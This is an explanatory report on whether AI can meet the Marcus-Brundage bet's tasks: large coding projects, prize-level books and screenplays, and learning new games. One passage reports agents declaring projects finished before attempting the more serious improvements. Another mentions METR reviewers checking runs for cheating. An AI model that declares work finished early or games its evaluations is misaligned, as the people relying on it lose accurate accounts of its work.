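A perfect score would not have proved the program bug-free either. If the tests were a random sample of everything people do with gotree, passing all 2,001 would justify 95% confidence only that the program fails less than once in about 670 uses.

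### MirrorCode's results

When MirrorCode launched, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Programs that failed typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt was perfect, and for another four the best attempt scored over 99%, according to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 466*. The models had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The bet requires reliability, so a model's average matters more than its best attempt.

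Reports differ on whether any model could rebuild the largest programs. The Decoder says every model failed, while the paper says Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The paper also describes the gotree attempts as successful, so it may be counting near-perfect results as successes.

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and other stronger models. Epoch AI has also made its leaderboard harder since the launch by dropping the small programs, which models could already rebuild reliably, so new scores are not comparable with the launch scores. Each model now gets three attempts at 15 larger programs in each of two languages, usually Go and Ada, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

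Memorisation is a serious concern, because the programs are open source and models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had. Models also rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, which they could not have done by copying the original from memory. Memory may still have helped them organise the code, and Epoch AI does not rule out some effect on the scores.

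A different objection, from a reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, so an agent can break the work into small pieces and never has to design anything complicated. This fairly describes a toolkit with 40 separate commands, but it is less convincing for pkl, because the parts of a language have to work together.

A similar benchmark from Meta gave a much worse result. *ProgramBench* has 200 programs, including the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video software, and none of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of them. The best model passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. But Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that agents had only six hours and a thousand steps, without the original project's tests to work from. Opus 4.7 needed more than twice that time for gotree. The two results are compatible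 because an agent needs plenty of time and a way to find its own mistakes, and some of Meta's programs are also far more complicated than gotree.

### METR's time horizon

Lines of code are a poor measure of how much work a program takes. One MirrorCode program, qsv_select, selects and reorders columns in a table, but Clark lists it at 87,000 lines, presumably because the count includes the larger toolkit it belongs to. METR instead measures a task by how long people need to complete it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

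METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt them. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

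METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes people time *t*, it can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

If a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours and, for simplicity, a *β* of 1, it succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take people less than five minutes. A system with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail often on quite short tasks, which is a problem for a bet that requires reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

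Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length, which the average doesn't show. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method becomes unreliable on long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that its updated set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but that it had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. If a model succeeds at most of these tasks, the curve falls to 50% beyond them, so the horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

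Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding gotree would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. The bet's code task would probably also take much longer than the 16-hour limit, so no time horizon from that set of tasks can show whether AI is ready for it.

Even within the measured range, equal proportional increases in the horizon do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

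METR has since begun testing longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. One new task was to design tests of AI systems that METR's researchers would find useful. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

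### Why easily checked work goes so well

It seems odd that a system can rebuild gotree but cannot design one useful test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) offers an explanation by separating software engineering (SWE) tasks where a system can easily check its work from those where it cannot.

When work is easy to check, the system can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. An early mistake does little lasting harm because a later test will probably reveal it. AI companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, since a computer can score the attempts. When checking is difficult or subjective, the system has to rely on its own judgement, which, according to the essay, is improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent.

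The essay estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's usual tasks. In March 2026, its author put the horizon on such work between a month and several years, assuming a good scaffold and a budget similar to the cost of human labour. The 90% horizon was much shorter. These are one researcher's estimates, partly based on private experiments, but MirrorCode's results fit them fairly well.

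In two of those experiments, agents worked on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The author spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally told the agents to keep going or clean up their code. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs rivalled a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The agents also tended to decide they had finished before trying the more serious improvements.

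Work inside companies seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. The Redwood essay estimates that AI's time horizon is two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

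### Requests from people who cannot program

A program built from a non-expert's request is harder to check than a MirrorCode program. Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks for a booking system but does not say what should happen when two customers choose the same slot at once, or when a stylist calls in sick. An agent rebuilding gotree can settle such questions by running the original program. The salon has no original, so the agent has to ask the owner, guess, or copy other booking systems. If it guesses wrong, its own tests may all pass because they rely on the same guess, while the owner sees an obvious bug.

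Detailed written requirements would remove much of this uncertainty. *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an overview of a software library and a separate specification for each feature. Its 150 tasks come from real libraries with a median length of 74,000 lines. Agents have to write each library from scratch, without the internet or the original code. The typical library easily exceeds the bet's minimum size, but the salon owner could not write such a specification, and the bet requires the AI to work out what she needs.

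The closest test of this ability is ViBench 2.0, from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it to an AI agent. In the test, agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, about 14 per product. Another AI agent then works through 544 test plans by using the finished products in a browser. A build passes only if it passes all of its test plans.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports that the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. These figures are plausible together because a product has 32 test plans on average, and if each passes independently 98% of the time, all 32 pass only 52% of the time. A customer who tries every feature will therefore often find something broken, even though any single feature will usually work.

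Over three releases of one family of models, the share of the public products that worked fully on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, and the cost per build fell by more than half. Replit uses the results to choose models for its own platform, which gives it a reason to measure accurately, though it also benefits if customers believe that agents are improving. The products are modelled on popular software, so an agent can often fill a gap in a request with a familiar design, which would work less well for a salon with unusual rules.

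Agents do much worse when they have to keep building on their own code through a long series of demanding requests. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tests this with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, where every step is an engineering job of several hours. The best of nine leading models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. If a model must complete every step to solve a task, 18.5% over ten steps implies about 84% success per step. An early design mistake can also make every later step harder. This matters for the bet because a non-expert who sees a first version will almost certainly ask for changes.

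### Bun, GitHub and a new operating system

Engineers used AI on much larger programs in 2026. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading that much code at one line per second would have taken the engineer more than 13 hours a day, so supervision must have relied mostly on tests and spot checks.

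A port like this is easy to check. The old version shows how the new one should behave, and Bun already had a large set of tests that do not depend on the language Bun is written in. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error. But tests cannot catch mistakes in behaviour they do not cover, and a perfectly faithful port would copy the original's bugs. Even at one defect per 100,000 lines, a program of Bun's size would have about five on average.

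In a still larger project, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and thought the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Here too, the engineers had a working product to compare with the new code and knew enough to notice when something looked wrong. Neither project tested whether a non-expert could have got the same result.

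Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that one Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder with no existing version to copy. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop, stores files, connects to a network and has windows, a login screen and an installer.

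This comes closer to the bet's task than the two rewrites do, since the model had to decide how the system should work. But the engineer was an expert, and operating systems are among the most thoroughly documented programs. Starting up on a laptop shows that the main parts work together, but not whether the system loses a file when the power fails or how it behaves on a different laptop. Anthropic called the system a prototype, and the features the company listed are weak evidence about the number of bugs.

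### How a panel could test the task

To test the code task directly, the bet's judges could have ten people who cannot program each ask an AI system for a program that would need more than 10,000 lines, then give professional testers a week with each result. A system that delivered a fully working program 65% of the time, the best rate on ViBench, would have about a 1% chance of getting all ten right.

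The bet's budget would improve those odds considerably, because a system could build each program many times, use other agents to look for bugs and ask the customer about every unclear case. This would probably remove most ordinary coding mistakes. It would help less with misunderstandings that neither the system nor the customer notices until the program is in use.

If the judges take "bug-free" to mean "no worse than good professional work", AI could probably pass by the end of 2027, and may already be able to pass on common kinds of software. If they require that a week of expert testing find no bugs in any of ten large programs, AI will probably fail, as would nearly every human software team.

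## Can AI write prize-level books and screenplays?

The Marcus-Brundage bet requires AI to write "Pulitzer-caliber" books and "Oscar-caliber" screenplays with little or no human involvement. To meet that standard, a book might have to win the prize, reach its shortlist, or be rated about as good as prize-winning books by expert readers who don't know who wrote which. AI already does well in blind tests of passages a page or two long. Evidence on whole books is much weaker, and evidence on screenplays is weaker still.

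### Why winning a prize is a poor test

Prizes are a noisy measure of quality even for human work. A Pulitzer jury nominates three works in each category. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Plan of Award* (2026), the board can then choose one of them, substitute another, or withhold the prize if nothing gets a majority. The fiction prize is for "distinguished fiction by an American author, preferably dealing with American life", which gives judges almost no specific criteria. An AI novel could lose and still be as good as the winner. Reaching the final three depends less on one vote, but finalists have to meet the same entry rules.

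Under the Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements*, authors must be US citizens or permanent residents, or have long had their main home in the country, so no language model qualifies as an author. But the guidelines do not mention AI and accept self-published books that have a print edition, so a person could enter an AI-written novel under their own name.

The Pulitzers are moving towards disclosure rather than a ban. In *2027 Pulitzer Prize Contest Open to Drama Entries* (2026), they ask playwrights whether they used AI tools and how the tools contributed. Books will come under a disclosure rule next year, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. Eight of the 2026 winners and finalists disclosed AI use, mostly to search large document collections. The prizes' administrator, Marjorie Miller, suggested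 that AI might not be appropriate for writing or editing the entries themselves, so a jury would probably hesitate to honour an openly AI-written novel, however good.

The Academy, which awards the Oscars, has gone further. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars®* (2026) requires screenplays to be "human-authored" and allows the Academy to ask for details of how a film used AI. Film-makers can still use AI in other ways, as Binns and Thomas (2026) point out in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, but a screenplay that AI wrote alone is ineligible, however good it is. The script also has to be made into a film and released in cinemas, so the award partly reflects the acting and directing. The rule could change before the bet ends, because the Academy expects to reassess its position on AI every year (Euronews, 2026).

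For now, work openly submitted as AI-written cannot win a screenplay Oscar and would struggle to win a Pulitzer. An entrant might win by hiding how much of the work a person did, but the bet's judges need that information.

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, named after a writer of very short science fiction, accepts entries from machines. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Hitoshi Matsubara set out to make a computer write stories like Hoshi's, and later entered the award, which gave the project a panel of judges and a deadline. In 2016 the organisers announced that at least one of 11 entries written partly by AI had passed the first of four rounds, but none won. News reports put the human share of the Matsubara team's work at about 80%, because people had chosen the plot and characters before the program produced any sentences.

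### Short passages, read blind

Language models did badly in the first careful comparisons with professional writers. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten expert writers to apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) got a more complicated result in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen.

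Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

In a second experiment, the researchers made 30 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. They trained each one further on a single living author's complete works, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

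The paper reports odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio compares the odds of choosing AI with the odds of choosing the human:

odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)/*p*] = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²

The experts' odds ratio for the quality of prompted AI writing was 0.13, which means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. As percentages, the results are:

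| Readers | How the AI was set up | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

General readers preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of prompted writing was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Popular taste matters for sales, but a bet on Pulitzer-level writing depends more on readers like the experts.

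Fine-tuning changed the experts' clear preference for human writing into a slight preference for AI writing. It also removed many of the clichés and other habits that make AI prose recognisable. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts therefore seem to have disliked the prompted passages partly because of faults that training can fix.

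Even so, the fine-tuned models beat talented early-career writers who were imitating someone else for $75, not prize-winning authors. Han Kang writing as herself would be much harder to beat. The instructions also specified the content in detail, so the models did not have to decide what to write about. On the other hand, all three models are now old, and current ones might satisfy the experts without fine-tuning.

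### From a passage to a book

A 100,000-word novel contains about 220 passages of 450 words, and they have to work together. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the models they tested could not yet sustain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words without human help.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) evaluated longer stories in *Towards A "Novel" Benchmark*. They collected 500 stories in English and Chinese, and the English ones ran from 3,000 to 12,000 words. Some had won literary awards, some were ordinary web stories, and others came from GPT-4o or a smaller model built for long texts. Eight annotators with a background in literature marked the well-written and badly written parts of each story and scored it from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it.

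In English, the award-winning stories averaged 4.60 for overall quality, the ordinary ones 4.08, and GPT-4o's 2.91. GPT-4o's grammar was almost as good as the award winners', but it scored far lower for variety of language, at 2.78 against 4.46.

The models' good writing was mostly in the first 40% to 60% of each story, while human stories stayed good to the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to later chapters repeating earlier ones. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, found an extreme case of repetition in a "memoir" the length of a short book that ChatGPT produced in 2022. The phrase "as an AI" occurs 110 times in it. In a stretch of *The Education of Henry Adams* of about the same length, the most common three-word phrase occurs 22 times.

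Repetition should be fairly easy to fix. GPT-4o could not write more than about 2,000 words at once, so Wang and colleagues had it plan a story and then write it chapter by chapter. A 2026 agent can keep a whole manuscript in its context window, search it for repeated images and rewrite it many times. A weak plot is harder to fix. *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues) describes models' long stories as too focused on making each event cause the next, neglecting the more complex shapes of human narratives. An agent can find mistakes in a program by running tests, but it has no comparable test for whether the middle of a novel is dull.

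The annotators also guessed whether a person or a model had written each story. They identified GPT-4o's English stories correctly 56% of the time, not much better than chance, although they scored those stories far below the award-winners. A novel that experts cannot identify as AI-written might therefore resemble a mediocre human one. To test for prize-level quality, judges would have to compare the quality of AI novels and prize finalists, preferably before publication so that nobody recognises them.

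### What model judges make of fiction

Two benchmarks that use model judges give almost opposite impressions of AI fiction.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories out of 5 for how deeply they deal with culture and power, emotion, and philosophical questions. It scored each story in five rounds, rechecking its evidence and looking for bias. Fifty of the stories were by canonical authors such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf, 30 came from commercial pulp magazines, and 20 were by AI models.

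| Quality scored | Canonical | Pulp | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 4.15 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| Cultural | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Philosophical | 3.95 | 3.68 | 2.59 |

AI came last on emotion, culture and philosophy, but it trailed the canon by much less on emotion than on the other two. Wang and Zhou suggest that models can learn to depict emotion from patterns in their training data, whereas culture and philosophy require a writer to take a stance.

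That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The AI stories came from versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama in a 2024 collection, and the researchers chose half of them for average or low quality, so they show little about the best systems of 2026.

The judge is also questionable. Its scores for canonical writers such as Chekhov and for pulp stories from *Weird Tales* did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so it is unlikely to identify a Pulitzer-level story. When GPT-5-mini was given only a story's title and author, the average scores hardly changed for any group, which Wang and Zhou take as a sign of robustness. The judge could have scored Kafka from critics' opinions in its training data, but an unknown AI story has no reputation to draw on. If the judge gave such a story much the same score without the text, it was probably not scoring the writing.

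AI does far better in Lin, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *WebNovelBench*, which compares models with more than 4,000 popular Chinese web novels. A model receives a synopsis of one chapter, covering its characters, plot and settings, and writes its own version. DeepSeek-V3 scores the result from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as sensory detail and distinctive dialogue. The benchmark then combines the scores:

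*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>8</sub>*z*<sub>8</sub>

Each *z* is how many standard deviations a score is above or below the average for the human novels, and each *w* is a weight. The weights are between 11.5% and 13.8%, so *s* is close to a plain average. A model's percentile is the share of human novels with the same or a lower *s*. The best of the 24 models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, ranked near the top, which Lin and colleagues interpret as the level of the best web novels.

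Lin and colleagues checked the judge, DeepSeek-V3, in two ways. It gave high scores to 25 winners of the Mao Dun Prize, a major Chinese literary award, and its scores for a sample of classic novels barely changed over 11 runs. The stable scores show only that the judge is consistent, since a biased judge can repeat the same mistake. The high scores for prizewinners are more useful evidence, but DeepSeek-V3 may have recognised the famous books. Lin and colleagues did not ask human readers to score the AI chapters.

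The comparison also favours the models. They were given the eight qualities and told that a critic would score their work on them, while the human authors were writing for readers. Two of the scores reward the amount of metaphor and sensory description, which models can supply without limit. Most of the AI passages were only 800 to 1,200 words long, and their plots came from human novels. One sample synopsis is of chapter 1,498 of a fantasy serial, and writing a lively version of one chapter is a very different task from keeping readers interested through the whole serial.

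### Prizes and publishers in 2026

In May 2026, readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". The story had just won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which drew 7,806 entries, according to Deccan Herald's *AI writing debate*. One judge had called its language "sublime". ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* reported that the AI detector Pangram flagged the story and two of the other four regional winners that year, but none of the winners from before 2025.

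Nazir denied using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated, concluded that he had not used it, and then named him the overall winner, according to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. The case therefore does not show that AI can win a literary prize, though it does show how hard it is to establish afterwards who wrote something. The Telegraph (India)'s *To be, or not to be* reported that Granta, the magazine that published the story, asked Claude, which replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence, and a detector finding no AI text would not prove much either, given how many passages by fine-tuned models Pangram missed.

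Whole novels have caused similar disputes. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after Pangram rated it 78% AI-generated, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Ballard said an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier version had used AI. In France, the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien's novel won the Prix du roman Fnac, and the same day he was accused of writing it with AI. He said he had used AI for research but not for writing. His Canadian publisher cut ties with him, and The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* reports that the novel was dropped from the longlist for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize.

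Either novel would be important evidence if AI had written it almost alone, because a publisher or a jury accepted the book. Nobody has established that it did. People dispute how much AI contributed, and the bet's judges would need a reliable answer.

A new French award, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, deals with this by requiring entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process. This should give a much better record of what people contributed. But the entries compete only with other AI-written fiction, so the winner might still be much worse than a Pulitzer finalist.

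### Non-fiction and screenplays

The bet's book task requires non-fiction as well as fiction. The Pulitzers for history, biography and general non-fiction are all for "appropriately documented" books, so an invented source could ruin an otherwise excellent book's chances. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 book about truth in the age of AI, contained quotations that AI had made up. A careful system could check every quotation against its source. It could probably write a history from digitised archives, but a book that depends on years of gaining people's trust would be much harder.

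Experiments on AI fiction have mostly tested prose, so there is little direct evidence about screenplays. A feature script typically has around 20,000 words, more than the longest English stories in Wang and colleagues' test but only about a fifth of a novel. Scripts contain little description, so a model has fewer chances to use the clichés that expert readers dislike. But scripts rely more on plot and dialogue to tell the story, and plot was a weakness in the long-fiction tests.

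The bet's judges could run a blind test by mixing AI scripts with scripts for acclaimed films that have not yet come out, then asking experienced screenwriters to rank them. They should not judge an AI script by how much audiences like the film made from it, because a good director and cast can rescue weak writing.

### How much help is too much

The Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk has said that language models are part of her creative process, but a masterpiece she wrote with their help would not count as having "little or no human involvement". To meet that condition, an AI system would have to choose a subject, plan, write and revise the book, and decide when it was finished.

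GPT-4o's stories seem to be much better when the plot comes from a human. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise human stories as outlines and write new versions from them. In English, these versions averaged 3.65 for overall quality, compared with 2.91 for stories GPT-4o planned itself. The two sets covered different genres, so the plots may not explain the whole difference.

Choosing between drafts is also a form of help. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that 100,000 words of raw AI text cost about $3. At that price, the bet's suggested budget of $1 million would buy more than 300,000 rough novels. If an editor read just 50 of them and picked the best, the editor's taste would shape the result. Without an editor, the system would have to recognise its own best work, and model judges have not been shown to be able to do this.

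The bet's suggested ten person-weeks per task would also be enough to edit a novel heavily. The judges will need to see the instructions and drafts, as the Prix Pascal's judges do, to tell whether people spent that time building the system or improving the book.

AI can probably already write a page of fiction that expert readers would accept as the work of a good young writer, and the best systems of late 2026 may manage a whole short story. A book that experts would rank with Pulitzer finalists is much harder, and the bet requires two, one fiction and one non-fiction. AI probably won't complete the book task by the end of 2027. The screenplay task looks somewhat easier because a script is much shorter than a book, but Brundage would still need AI to produce one and expert readers to rank it with the year's best.

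## Can AI learn a new game, write an obituary or draft a legal brief?

Games are the easiest of these three tasks to grade, because the game shows whether the player has won. Under the Marcus-Brundage bet, AI must learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in the game's world. Someone has to check every claim in a brief or an obituary and then judge the writing.

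### ARC-AGI-3

The closest test of whether AI can learn a new game is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. A player might discover that one key rotates an arm, and later that the level ends when the arm touches a block. Later levels combine rules the player learned in earlier ones.

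The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and green doesn't mean "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. The 110 private games are harder than the public ones and work differently.

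Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

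The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Here *h* is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

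On ARC-AGI-3, a system that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%, even though it had worked out all the rules. One that matched people on the first four levels of each game but never finished the fifth would score 67%. The bet sets no limit on extra actions, so a system could score badly and still learn the basics of a game.

In the first results, from March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Even a model that matched people on only the introductory level of every five-level game would have scored 6.7%.

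Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results below. The blogger thezvi quotes the November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date reported | Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
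| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. Before each move, the model reasons in private text that the player's record does not show. The standard scaffold discards this reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down, so the model can forget why it made earlier moves. The other setup keeps the reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets too long.

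OpenAI tested these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. With them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives any advice about puzzles, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. The settings mattered more than extra thinking for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% with them and its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% without them at maximum effort.

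Most of the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra seems to come from memory rather than an inability to work out rules. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It considers the standard scaffold the fairer way to compare developers, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For the bet, the 100% is more relevant, because the judges have to decide what an AI system can do, and the system includes its memory. The perfect run cost only $4,100, or about $75 for each of the 55 games in the test set.

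But a scaffold can give too much help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one built by researchers who had seen some of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. A scaffold like that contains its designers' ideas about particular puzzles, whereas OpenAI's settings helped across games that nobody outside the foundation was supposed to have seen.

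Targeted training is a more serious worry. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. When Gemini 3 took one of those tests, it used the test's number code for colours, which the prompt didn't mention. Practice on similar games may explain some of the rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months. The private games limit this problem but can't remove it.

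ARC Prize says GPT-6 Astra's results on its games do not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long argued for. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is.

### Pokémon and Slay the Spire

Commercial games are longer and richer than the games in ARC-AGI-3, but models have been trained on text about the famous ones. *Pokémon Red* came out in 1996, and a model trained on guides to it can name the first gym leader and explain how to beat him.

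In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. She allowed only a generic scaffold and no special training. She counted this forecast as achieved when she scored her predictions in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished the remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, in about 50 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *FireRed* too, using only the picture on the screen.

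AI has done less well at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting up a tower. Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would match a top player with 50 hours of practice. In one project, agents won 6 of 10 games at the standard difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly harder setting, even with a scaffold built for the game. Winning none of 21 games would be unlikely if the true win rate at that setting were above about 13%.

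But the bet requires only the basics, and Cotra's target is far beyond them. Someone who wins even occasionally at the standard difficulty has learned how to play. GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model is therefore less likely to have relied on memorised guides, although it could have learned a lot from the first game.

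The bet's "minutes or hours" is ambiguous because a player can act slowly without learning slowly. If Opus 4.7's *Pokémon Red* run lasted two months, it averaged one step every 46 seconds. At one step a second, it would have taken 31 hours. The number of steps is a better measure of how much experience a player needed. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the human baseline.

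Cotra prefers to compare how much computing a child and a model use. She puts a child's brain at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a leading model at about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per token. On those figures, a model would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to match the child. This makes Fable look like a very efficient learner, but estimates for the brain are rough, and the comparison leaves out the computing used to train the model.

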